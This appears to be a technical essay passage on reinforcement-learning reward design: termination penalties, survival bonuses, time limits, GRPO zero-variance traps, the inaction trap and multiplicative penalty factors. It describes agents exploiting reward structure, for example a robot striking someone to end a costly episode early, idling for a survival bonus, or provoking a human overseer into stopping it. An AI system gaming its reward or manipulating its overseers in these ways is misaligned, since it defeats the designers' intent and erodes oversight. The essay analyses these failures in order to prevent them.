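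Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within a fixed time. When the reward period at the end was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which was harmless in simulation but would have made the real robot crash. They gave the reward throughout the last second of a six-second episode, so the robot had to arrive and stand still.

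### When ending the episode pays

Ending the episode deters violations only if the remaining steps would have earned a positive total reward. Suppose the designer wants the robot to hurry and subtracts 1 point per step until it delivers the parcel, which ends the trip. Delivering at step 60 then returns −60, while hitting someone at step 5 ends the episode with a return of −5, so the best policy is to hit someone as soon as possible. Zero matters here because termination replaces all the remaining rewards with zeros, whereas it has no special role when a designer compares additive penalties.

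If every step instead earns a positive reward, the agent has a reason to prolong the episode, even by putting off the end of the task. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Reward Learning with Trees*, where they learned reward functions for simulated aircraft from judgements about which of two flights was better. They gave all the rewards for a task the same sign, and chose negative rewards for landing, where the end of an episode usually means success, so that the aircraft would not linger in the air.

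*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a test with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In one version every step gives a reward of +1, so the agent should continue, and in the other every step gives −1, so it should end the episode. The test is for *imitation learning* programs, which work out a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Many of them wrongly give the terminal state a value of zero regardless of the rewards they have learned elsewhere, which biases the agent towards long or short episodes.

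*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both errors in larger tasks. When the learned rewards were always positive, agents ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well where only completing the task could end the episode. In environments with several endings, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes, because agents took whatever ending they could reach. Such an agent can look good if an evaluator measures only how quickly its episodes end.

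### Remedies and their side effects

A designer can fix the sign problem with a penalty on termination, a *survival bonus* for every step without a failure, or rewards that are never negative. The table compares three trips: a delivery at step 60, a strike at step 5, and 100 steps of wandering.

| Reward | Deliver | Strike | Wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 a step | −60 | −5 | −100 |
| −1 a step, −60 for a strike | −60 | −65 | −100 |
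| −1 a step, −100 for a strike | −60 | −105 | −100 |
| −1 a step, survival bonus of 2 a step | 60 | 5 | 100 |
| 0 a step, 50 for a delivery | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A termination penalty of 60 deters a robot that can find the address, but a lost robot still gets a higher return from a strike than from wandering. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter the agent even at its least competent. But a large penalty can make the agent too cautious. When Sun and colleagues lowered the reward given at termination in three navigation tasks, their agents committed slightly fewer violations but also earned slightly less.

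The survival bonus makes a strike unattractive, but it also makes wandering the best of the three trips. A delivery reward of more than 40 points would correct this. Pardo and colleagues saw the same failure in Hopper. One agent, trained without discounting and unable to see the remaining time, learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

If the robot receives no reward or penalty per step, it has no reason to end the trip early or to prolong it. But it also learns nothing until it happens to make a delivery, and if it never delivers, ending the episode after a strike doesn't reduce its reward.

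Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, chose rewards that are never negative. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, using graded terminations that multiply each step's reward by 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of termination. This factor shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If the robot exceeds a torque limit, for example, its penalty for using too much power also gets smaller. They therefore replaced each penalty on a quantity ψ, such as power, with a reward for keeping it low:

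$$r = e^{-\psi/\mu}$$

The constant μ sets how quickly the reward falls. For power, μ is half the motors' nominal peak, so the reward is 1 at zero power and about 0.14 at the peak.

The rule that every reward term must be non-negative is stricter than it has to be. Suppose a step gives 1 point for the task and a power penalty of 0.4, and a violation raises δ from 0 to 0.25. The violation lowers the total from 0.6 to 0.45. It would raise the total only if the penalty exceeded the task reward. With a penalty of 1.6, for example, the total rises from −0.6 to −0.45. Only the sign of the total matters, though making every term non-negative is an easy way to keep the total from going negative.

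The positive form also has side effects. A motionless robot earns the full power reward because it uses no mechanical power by this measure, which works like a survival bonus for doing nothing. Because the reward flattens out, doubling the power from the peak lowers the reward by only another 0.12 points, whereas a proportional penalty would double.

A further remedy is to stop treating the time after a termination as worth zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), an imitation-learning method, learns a separate reward r_a for the absorbing state. The return from the final step T then becomes

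$$R_T = r_T + \sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-T}\, r_a$$

so an ending can be good or bad depending on whether the expert's episodes ended that way. The infinite sum equals γr_a/(1 − γ), but using that value directly made training much less stable than letting the algorithm learn it. A designer who writes the rewards by hand could do something similar by continuing to charge the robot 1 point a step after a strike, until step 100. A strike would then return −100, the same as wandering.

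Simulated benchmarks differ in how they score the final step. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method that lets a recovery controller take over from the learning agent, lists the conventions for three simulated robots. HalfCheetah receives an explicit one-point penalty for a fall. For Go1, the total reward cannot go below zero and the bonus for being upright stops, so the final step earns no reward. Ant still receives its usual bonus of 1 on the step that ends the episode, minus the penalties for movement and contact. Results for the same algorithm on these robots may therefore differ partly because of how each benchmark scores a fall.

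### A time limit is not a violation

Training episodes also end because time runs out, and a learning algorithm should not treat this as a failure. Many algorithms keep a *value estimate* v̂(s), a prediction of the return from state s onwards. After each step they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state s′. Pardo and colleagues argue that the target should leave out the future only when the environment itself ends the episode:

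$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if a violation or other true ending occurs}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the robot works all day, and the designer splits its training into 100-step episodes only so that it practices in different streets. With γ = 0.99 and 1 point a step, a safe stretch of pavement is worth about 100 points. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a true ending, the target for the last state is 1. The robot may pass the same stretch in the middle of another episode, where the target is close to 100, so the estimate settles between the two. The error affects better agents more, because they reach the time limit more often. On some walking tasks, Pardo and colleagues found that agents without information about the remaining time at first kept up with agents that had it, then stopped improving.

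The reverse mistake is to add v̂(s′) after a strike, which removes the sanction by crediting the robot with the reward that termination was meant to take away.

With the correct target, agents can learn long-lasting behaviour from short episodes. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent on 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, an agent trained on 50-step episodes had to push a cube to one goal after another for 1,000 steps. It reached far more goals than an agent that treated the time limit as an ending.

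When the deadline is part of the task, the algorithm should count nothing after the time limit, but the agent needs to see how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues compare three agents in a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 points, where each move loses a point and an episode lasts three steps. An agent that could see the time went to the nearest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed put. An agent that kept estimating value beyond the limit learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere, which is right if time is unlimited. A standard agent with neither change set off for the nearest goal even when it was too far away to reach in time.

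Rudin and colleagues trained a robot on a task with a true deadline. They gave the robot the remaining time as an input and removed the estimate of value beyond the limit, which made training more stable. A designer therefore has to decide whether the finished agent will face the same deadline before choosing whether to count value beyond it. Violation counts also need to distinguish failures from timeouts. For example, *SafeExplorer* records a cost of 1 when a robot fails and 0 when time runs out.

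### The early-terminated decision process

To convert a constrained problem without randomness into one whose episodes end early, Sun and colleagues keep a running total of the cost, b. Once b exceeds the limit C, the agent moves to the absorbing state s_e and receives r_e:

$$(\text{next state},\ \text{reward}) = \begin{cases} \text{as before} & \text{if } b \le C\\ (s_e,\ r_e) & \text{if } b > C\end{cases}$$

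The result, an *early-terminated Markov decision process*, has no separate constraint, so any ordinary learning algorithm can work on it.

The proof that it has the same best policy is short. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers the change, so it earns exactly the same return in both problems. A policy that exceeds the limit at step h earns only its rewards up to that step, plus r_e. The best return in the new problem is therefore

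$$V^{*} = \max\left\{\max_{\text{obey}}\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t,\;\; \max_{\text{break}}\sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t + r_e\right\}$$

The first term is the best return in the constrained problem. Lowering r_e reduces only the second term, so when r_e is low enough, the best policy obeys the constraint.

The r_e needed can be modest. On the crowded pavement, the robot earns 0.6 points a step within the speed limit and 1 above it. If one step of speeding ends the trip, the best obedient trip returns 60. The best disobedient trip obeys for 99 steps and speeds on the last. It returns 60.4 before r_e is added, because Sun and colleagues count the reward on the violating step. Any r_e below −0.4 therefore makes obedience optimal. The break-even point is the same as for an additive penalty because the robot has no further reward to lose on the last step.

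The proof needs a budget that applies to every episode. If chance affects the outcome, a limit on the *average* cost is a different and looser rule. Sun and colleagues' bomb game has an average budget of 0.1 hits per game. Since hits are whole numbers, a termination rule with C = 0.1 would end any game at the first hit. With a positive budget, the agent's observations must also include the remaining budget and time.

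#### Savings from states the agent need not learn

Suppose that any entry into a forbidden region ends the episode. The algorithm can then replace all the forbidden states with the single absorbing state and learn nothing about them. Sun and colleagues measure the benefit by *regret*, the total reward an algorithm loses during learning compared with the best policy. For deterministic problems, the worst-case regret is proportional to the number of states, which leads to the ratio

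$$\frac{\text{worst regret without termination}}{\text{worst regret with termination}} \;\ge\; \frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}$$

where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. With 1,000 states, of which 900 are forbidden, the ratio is about 9.9. If only 100 are forbidden, it is about 1.1. The ratio leaves out the further saving from shorter episodes. But it compares worst cases, and the worst case without termination can be a problem whose constraint rules out no policy at all, so it doesn't predict the speed-up on a particular task.

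#### The narrow range of experience

Termination also keeps the agent from seeing much of the permitted region. Sun and colleagues had agents move at random from the centre of a map with strips of lava. The agents spread widely when lava did not end the episode, but rarely got far from the start when it did. They therefore had little experience of the places they would have to cross to reach a goal.

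To help the agent generalise from this limited experience, they added a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps for the agent. They combined it with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The recurrent network helped most when every episode began at the same point, because the agent already saw a wider range of states when starting points were spread across the map. A designer who controls the simulator can therefore reduce the problem by varying where episodes begin.

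In their maze task, the agent had 32 steps to get from the centre to a target. It earned 30 points for each step at the target and lost 0.1 for each step elsewhere. An agent that never found the target would lose up to 3.2 points, so with r_e = 0 it would have done better to walk into the lava. They set r_e to −10. Their method succeeded in ten out of ten runs on an easy maze and eight out of ten on a hard one. The best results among three other methods were four out of ten on the easy maze and two out of ten on the hard one.

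For tasks with a budget of allowed violations, Sun and colleagues ignored the budget and ended the episode at the first violation. This gave the best final results among the methods they compared, with high rewards and few violations. In a car-driving task it even beat a version that tracked the remaining budget. But they also describe a case where this approach must fail. The agent starts inside a closed ring of forbidden ground and has a budget for one crossing. If the first crossing ends every episode, the agent never learns what to do outside the ring.

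The lava task in *HASARD* shows how much ending the episode can change the problem. Lava covers 60% to 80% of the floor, depending on the difficulty level. In the soft version, an agent that crosses lava to reach an item or another platform loses some health. In the hard version, lava is fatal, so the agent cannot learn routes that include even a short crossing.

In other tasks, early termination helped the agent discover the right behaviour. Sun and colleagues trained three simulated walking robots without a survival bonus. With or without the recurrent network, the agents learned to move forward only when a fall ended the episode. The rule against falling did not conflict with the task, since a robot that moves well stays upright. Ending the episode kept the agents from collecting large amounts of experience lying on the ground.

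### When a person ends the episode

The person supervising a robot may stop it without explaining why. In Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, an overseer adds up hidden costs as the agent acts and becomes more likely to intervene as they accumulate. The probability of termination at step h is

$$p_h = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t - b\right)\right)}$$

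where b here stands for the overseer's patience. With b = 4 and a cost of 1 for each rude manoeuvre, an operator watching the delivery robot stops it with probability 0.02 on a step before any rudeness, 0.12 after two rude manoeuvres and 0.5 after four. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

The last action before the operator stops the robot may not be the one that upset the operator. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of each action from the whole record of terminations, including the steps on which the operator did not intervene. They prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Estimation is hardest when the operator almost always or almost never intervenes, because one more bad action then barely changes the probability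 of intervention.

The agent uses these estimates to judge how much future reward it can expect to collect. A reward counts only if the overseer has let the episode continue until then:

$$\text{expected return} = r_1 + (1-p_1)\,r_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,r_3 + \dots$$

The survival probabilities act as a discount factor that falls as costs build up. An agent that cannot estimate these probabilities may overvalue rewards it is unlikely to receive.

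Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, collecting coins annoyed a simulated passenger. In another, five people marked where they would have stopped the car because of continual discomfort. A model trained on 512 of these terminations then replaced them. They also used a version of the arcade game Breakout with hidden costs for keeping the paddle in certain areas. The scores exclude any penalties.

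| Method | Driving, coins | Driving, human model | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Fixed penalty on termination | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Learned costs | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Learned costs, plus a penalty on predicted cost | 6.0 | 11.8 | 2.3 |

Learning the costs helped in all three tasks, although training took an average of 67% longer across the tests. Adding a penalty for predicted displeasure helped with the human model but hurt in the other two tasks, so a designer cannot assume it will improve on termination alone.

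Tennenholtz and colleagues say that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer can earn more. This relies on their assumption that every reward is between 0 and 1. If each step had a negative reward, an agent could use the same estimates to provoke the overseer into stopping it. Even with positive rewards, the agent learns what the overseer will tolerate, which may differ from what is safe. In the driving game, the passenger forgets mistakes after 30 decisions, so the agent has no reason to avoid a bad manoeuvre if it can wait that long before the next one.

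### Rules that suit termination

Termination fits a violation that the agent cannot undo. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use it this way for their lunar robot. An episode's reward ends if the body tilts past 90 degrees, because the robot is unlikely to get up again and the mission would be over. It also ends if anything but a foot hits the ground or an obstacle, or if a foot strikes the ground too hard, which in lunar gravity can launch the robot into uncontrolled flight. Briefly exceeding the limits on joint speed or torque brings only a limited chance of termination, since the robot can correct the problem and continue.

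Ending the episode also makes sense when the agent has nothing useful to learn after the violation. Sun and colleagues argue that the best policy never breaks the rule, so practice after a violation is wasted. Their argument is convincing for a walking robot that has fallen over, if engineers will always pick it up. It is less convincing for a speed limit, because a delivery robot will sometimes exceed the limit on a slope and needs practice in braking.

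Even when a strike ends the episode, the designer may need to add a penalty, because the agent forfeits little return near the end of a trip. If breaking any one of many rules ends the episode, an untrained agent may break one on every attempt before it has earned any reward.

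## Zero-reward traps

Suppose four of the delivery robot's trips end in a strike on the first step, before it has earned any reward. All four score 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. The same holds for any shared score c:

$$A_i \;\propto\; r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j \;=\; c - c \;=\; 0$$

The scores then no longer push the policy anywhere.

Charging for the strike does not help while every trip ends in one. With a penalty of 1 point, the scores are −1, −1, −1 and −1, their mean is −1, and the advantages are again zero. *BV-Blend* (2026), a paper on baselines for training language models, proves the general result for GRPO. The penalty starts to work only when some trip avoids it. If one of the four does, the scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0. A designer who instead pays 1 point for a clean trip gets 0, 0, 0 and 1. The advantages are the same in both cases: −0.58 for each failure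 and +1.73 for the success. Learning stops because the scores are equal, whatever their value. (A gate on the whole trip can cause this even when the trips differed, by setting all their scores to zero, which is the reason for putting a floor under a penalty factor.)

Almost equal scores have a very different effect from equal ones, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.001 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, unless the algorithm adds a comparatively large constant to the denominator. If the scoring is slightly noisy, a group of identical failures can therefore produce a full-strength update in a random direction.

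### What can still move the policy

The argument applies to algorithms that compare whole attempts with their average. Algorithms that estimate the value of each action can learn from a run of identical failures, because each penalty lowers the estimate for the action just tried and makes untried actions look better by comparison. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes tests on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one version, each step costs 1 point until the car reaches the goal, so all failed attempts of the same length have the same total. The agents still received a learning signal on every step, and finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck.

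Even in GRPO, the policy may keep changing when all the scores are equal, because designers often add terms that don't depend on the scores. A *KL penalty* discourages the model from drifting from a reference model, and an *entropy bonus* encourages varied output. *ExTra* (2026), a method for encouraging exploration, shows that when the scores are equal, the reward-driven part of the update is exactly zero and only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts.

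Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, measured how much the task and the KL and entropy terms each contributed to updates in language models trained to act over several turns. They sorted the training questions into six groups by how much the scores for the same question varied. The task's contribution grew with this variation, while the contribution of the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same and dominated where scores barely varied. They think this causes "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but hardly depends on the question.

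### How often scores are equal

Rules multiply quickly on a robot with many joints. With 60 constraints, each of which the robot breaks on 5% of steps independently of the others, the chance that a step is clean is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6%. Ten clean steps in a row would happen about 4 times in 100 trillion. For an even chance of getting through a 500-step episode, the robot could break each constraint on only one step in about 43,000. Real violations tend to come together, since one stumble can push several joints over their limits, so clean steps are more common than this calculation suggests. If all 60 violations always coincided, 95% of steps would be clean.

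When the designer scores each attempt only as a success or failure, all G attempts in a group get the same score with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the success rate. The first term is the chance that all attempts succeed, and the second is the chance that all fail.

| Success rate | All 8 attempts score the same | All 64 attempts score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | practically never |
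| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

The last row matches the 1% row because a group of identical successes is as uninformative as a group of identical failures. Groups of successes do less harm, since the agent can already do the task, but the attempts are still wasted.

Equal scores are common in language-model training. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a small model answer 37,970 competition mathematics problems eight times each. It never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%, so at first it would have learned nothing from more than half of the problems. During training on randomly chosen problems, 62% of groups of attempts at the same problem had equal scores when each group had 4 attempts, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. The percentage falls slowly because most of these groups come from problems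 that the model almost always or almost never solves.

### The test on Solo-12

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the Solo-12 robot to walk under more than 60 constraint terms, covering such things as joint torque, foot impacts and posture. They trained each method four times and averaged the results on flat ground in simulation. The robot failed to learn when any violation ended the episode, and also when they made every constraint hard, with a total reward of 0 in both cases. Their own method, which uses graded terminations, reached 682.9, and the competing method, which builds the constraints into the learning algorithm, reached 593.2.

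Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the first zero occurs because the robot may always be violating something early in training, so it gets no feedback from either the reward or the constraints. This is a conjecture, since the final rewards and torque violations they report do not show whether the early attempts all scored the same.

Their settings allow a rough check. Each update used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, or 98,304 steps, and the simulation continued after a violation, so any clean step (one with no violations) could earn reward. If the robot broke each constraint on 5% of steps, about 4,500 steps per update would be clean and the scores would differ. At 25%, there would be only about one clean step every 320 updates. An untrained robot could plausibly break constraints that often because it moves almost at random, especially since some of the constraints limit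 how abruptly its joint commands may change.

Equal scores explain the second zero less well. In this experiment, making every constraint hard meant that the largest violations always ended the episode, while smaller ones did so only some of the time. Attempts with smaller violations should therefore have kept some reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues say only that such strict enforcement hinders exploration.

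Ending the episode at a violation worked for the walking robots of Sun and colleagues, but the only violation was a fall. An untrained robot takes a moment to fall, and some attempts last longer than others, so scores vary even at the start of training.

### When doing nothing scores best

An agent can also stop making progress even when its attempts score differently. Suppose the delivery robot loses 50 points for a strike and is still clumsy. Three trips on which it sets out score −35, −20 and −45, and on a fourth it stays at the depot and scores 0. The advantages are −0.59, +0.29, −1.18 and +1.47, so the update mainly teaches the robot to stay at the depot. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a paper on language-model agents, calls this the *inaction trap*. It attributes the trap to training on a penalty alone, which reduced success to zero in every run of the paper's test. The trap can also occur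 when there is a reward for the task, if the agent is not yet good enough to earn it.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this trap in a 90-centimetre humanoid robot. On stepping stones and balance beams, a robot trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. With only the usual reward for matching a commanded speed, it never learned to cross.

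Their reward weights show why halting was attractive. A robot told to walk straight ahead gets up to 2 points per step for matching the forward speed, 2 for matching the commanded turning rate (here zero) and 1.1 for staying upright. If it stands still, it keeps the last two and earns at least 3.1 of a possible 5.1 points. Ignoring the smaller penalties, and assuming that a failed crossing ends the episode at once, trying to cross has a higher expected reward than standing still only if it succeeds more than about 61% of the time, which is unlikely on a balance beam early in training.

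Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 points whenever the forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. With the bonus, the best possible reward is 6.6 and the break-even success rate is about 47%. The wide range also lets the robot slow down at an obstacle without losing the bonus.

*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) uses a similar bonus in a maze. Touching a wall loses the robot 0.5 points, as much as it earns by advancing 1% of the route. Early in training, a robot that touches walls more often than once per 1% of the route would score higher by standing still. The paper therefore adds a bonus of 0.02 points for each step of forward movement, so the bonus from 25 steps offsets one contact. It also keeps the wall penalty moderate, since a stronger one would stop the robot from learning to go through gaps.

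The trap can occur without a penalty. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), an inspection robot stayed in one place because it could collect reward by facing its target, and a reward term for movement helped it leave. The Solo-12 robot may have had a mild version of the problem. When it was rewarded for matching the commanded speed, the real robot often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. Chane-Sane and colleagues then made the speed a constraint, so that standing still counted as a violation. Success rose to 85%, but the robot exceeded its torque limit 1.8% of the time, up from 0.3%.

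### Telling the traps apart in the logs

In the inaction trap, once the delivery robot stays at the depot on every trip, all its trips score 0 and all the advantages are zero, just as when every trip ended in an immediate strike. A designer can tell the two cases apart only by looking at earlier batches.

| What the log records | Zero-reward trap | Inaction trap |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores within a group | zero from the start | positive at first, then shrinks |
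| Average score | flat | rises to the score for doing nothing, then flat |
| Violations per attempt | stay high | fall towards zero |
| Distance covered, or actions taken | hardly change | fall |
| Episode length, if violations end the episode | stays short | grows to the time limit |

A falling violation count on its own can look like success, so the designer has to check it against a measure of task performance, such as parcels delivered. The designer can also score a scripted agent that does nothing. If that agent beats the current policy's average score, the reward is pushing the policy towards inaction.

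Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used program for training language models, logs the fraction of attempts that belong to groups with identical rewards. This figure does not distinguish groups that all failed from groups that all succeeded, so interpreting it also requires the average reward. The program also logs the standard deviation of rewards over the whole batch, which can mislead. If a model always answers half of the questions correctly and the other half wrongly, the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the scores within each group are equal and the model learns nothing.

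verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), the documentation of a similar program for image generators, treats a fraction of equal-score groups that stays above 0.5 as a warning. It adds that the average spread within groups usually starts to fall earlier. The threshold of 0.5 is only a prompt to investigate. Koyluoglu's model still improved with 4 attempts per problem, when 62% of groups had equal scores.

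The fraction of problems on which every attempt fails may be more informative. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between this fraction and performance, measured at many points in two training runs. Part of that correlation is inevitable, because a weaker model fails more problems. A healthy-looking gradient or steady entropy is poor evidence of learning, since the KL and entropy terms can produce both. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, entropy had a slightly negative correlation with final performance.

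Designers can do some of this checking before training. Li and Shi recommend sampling a few attempts from the untrained model and measuring how much their scores vary. If the scores do not vary at all, the reward or the starting conditions need to change before training begins.

### More attempts and better-chosen tasks

The most direct remedy is to try more often. At a success rate of 1%, the agent needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% it needs about 3,000. Putting the same number of attempts into larger groups does not make a first success more likely. With 64 attempts at a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one is 47% whether they form one group or eight.

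*Resampling* means generating extra groups, discarding those whose attempts all score the same, and continuing until the batch is full. DAPO, a 2025 training method for language models, uses it. If every task has a 1% success rate, DAPO must generate about 13 groups of 8, or 104 attempts, for each group it keeps. In Koyluoglu's mathematics experiment, where many problems had success rates above 1%, DAPO generated 2.1 times as many attempts as a method without resampling.

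Koyluoglu's own method is meant to avoid the waste by predicting which problems will give varied scores. It sorts problems into categories by how often the model solved them before training, keeps an estimate of the current spread of scores in each category, and draws mostly from categories with a high estimate. It occasionally revisits the others in case the model has improved. Across ten combinations of batch and group size, this removed between 55% and 96% of the equal-score groups. The best accuracy rose from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% before training.

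However, the share of equal-score groups removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The configuration with 4 problems and 4 attempts each removed 55% of its equal-score groups but scored 1.4 points worse than random selection. The gain was larger when each batch covered a wider range of difficulty, though Koyluoglu could not show that this was the cause. Removing equal-score groups avoids wasted computation, but the resulting batch can still cover too narrow a range of difficulty.

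Better selection also did not increase the number of problems the model solved at least once in 16 test attempts, though it did increase the number solved in all 16. If the success rate is exactly zero, no selection method can produce a difference in scores, and resampling would never end.

### Partial credit

Partial credit can separate attempts that all fail. If the robot's four undelivered trips cover 10%, 20%, 35% and 40% of the route, a reward for distance ranks them. Li and Shi write the total score as R = O + βΦ, where O is the score for the outcome, Φ is the partial credit and β is its weight. Within a group, the variance is

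$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}(O) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero and all the learning signal comes from differences in Φ. If the agent never gets far enough to earn any partial credit, Φ is also the same for every attempt, and adding it provides no learning signal.

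Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ran into this problem when they trained a small language model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. The network had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never succeeded at first. One method they tried credited each step of the answer by how much it raised the success rate of three trial continuations. No continuation ever succeeded, so every step got zero credit. A method that rewards the model for getting at least one correct answer in several attempts also failed.

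A third method judged the steps using a stronger model that could already solve 65% or 85% of the tasks. About half of the steps or more then had a non-zero advantage, but the small model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger model was too different from the one in training. Learning therefore requires differences in score that favour behaviour that leads to success.

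### Easier tasks and easier starts

Prakash and Buvanesh got the model to learn the hard task by adding networks with five branches of five nodes, without changing the algorithm. Adding networks with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not work, because the model learned shortcuts, such as checking just two branches, that failed on the hard networks. When the researchers included all the sizes together, the model again learned the hard task, so a designer may not have to guess the right difficulty in advance.

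*POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) found the opposite in mathematics. A model was trained on 256 hard problems and 256 that it could already solve about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, it made faster progress on them at first but ended up solving fewer. Mixing in easier problems, which the model solved about 60% of the time, made the result worse. Qu and colleagues explain that the updates favour problems on which the model already earns reward. They also tried an entropy bonus, which made the output increasingly random without making more problems solvable.

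The two results are compatible if easy tasks help only when the procedure that solves them also solves the hard ones. Systematic search works on a star-shaped network of any size, but two mathematics problems may have little in common. In Qu and colleagues' experiment with one easy and one hard problem, a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one, which fits this explanation.

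A designer can instead keep the hard task and start the agent closer to the end. If the delivery robot has a 90% chance of getting through each step, it completes a 100-step trip about 3 times in 100,000, but a trip that starts 10 steps from the address succeeds 35% of the time. As the robot improves, the designer can move the start farther from the address. Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to terrain, promoting a robot to a harder level when it covers enough ground and demoting it when it does badly.

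For a mathematics problem, an easier start can be the first part of a written solution. Qu and colleagues gave the model a short opening from a human solution, told it to build on that, and mixed these guided problems with the original ones. What the model learned on the guided problems carried over to the unguided ones. It solved 10% more of the hard problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes the openings from correct answers produced by earlier training runs or other models. Both methods need at least one correct solution to each hard problem.

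### Demonstrations

A demonstration can show an agent behaviour that it would never try on its own. In one of Li and Shi's tests, agents had to request access before they could change a file. Every method based on reward alone failed, but a single demonstration led to perfect success. But Qu and colleagues found that training a model to imitate solutions often limited what it gained from reinforcement learning afterwards.

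Demonstrations can also supply starting states. Chen and colleagues used internet videos to record the movements of people climbing and vaulting over obstacles, converted these movements to the robot's body, and started each training episode at a random moment in the recording. The robot could then practise the landing of a vault before it was able to take off. They report that the robot did not learn the most dynamic movements without these starts.

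Easier starts and demonstrations can also get an agent out of the inaction trap, because they raise its success rate enough that trying scores better than standing still. More attempts and resampling do not help with this trap. If standing still scores best, a larger sample only makes that clearer, and resampling keeps the groups in which attempts that moved scored worse than those that didn't.

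## Penalty factors that multiply the reward, and why they need a floor

In the inaction trap, three of the delivery robot's trips earned 15, 30 and 5 points, but a 50-point deduction for a strike lowered their scores to −35, −20 and −45. Staying at the depot scored 0. If a strike halves the score instead, the trips score 7.5, 15 and 2.5. Their advantages are then +0.22, +1.53 and −0.65, compared with −1.09 for staying at the depot, so the robot learns to set out.

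A designer with several rules can give each one its own factor:

$$R = r \times f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n, \qquad 0 \le f_i \le 1$$

Here r is the task reward, either for one step or for a whole attempt. It must not be negative, because a penalty factor would then raise the reward toward zero instead of lowering it. Graded termination has the same problem.

Designers also multiply rewards to stop an agent from neglecting one requirement and making up for it with another, which is why *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) prefers a multiplicative length penalty for language models. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues, whose lunar robot must bring its hand to a given position and orientation, multiply a position reward by an orientation reward. This limits how much one can make up for the other, because when one reward is close to zero, raising the other adds little to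 the product. But the product can still rise when one reward improves and the other gets worse, although they write that it does not. If the position reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the orientation reward falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the product rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

### How one zero hides everything else

With two factors, the product rule of calculus gives the effect of small changes on the score:

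$$dR = f_1 f_2\,dr \;+\; r f_2\,df_1 \;+\; r f_1\,df_2$$

Here dR stands for the difference in score between two attempts that are nearly alike.

Suppose f₁ is the factor for striking people and f₂ the factor for speeding. If f₁ is zero, the first and third terms vanish, so the score no longer depends on how far the robot got or whether it kept to the speed limit. Only the middle term is left, which rewards an improvement in f₁. If f₁ falls to zero gradually, for instance as the robot passes closer to people, that term can still guide the robot back from the edge of the zero region. If f₁ is a gate, a slightly less serious violation still scores zero, so the middle term vanishes too.

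When r is zero, the second and third terms are also zero. A factor therefore has no effect on a robot that speeds in the wrong direction, and the robot learns nothing about speeding until it starts making progress.

### What a floor restores

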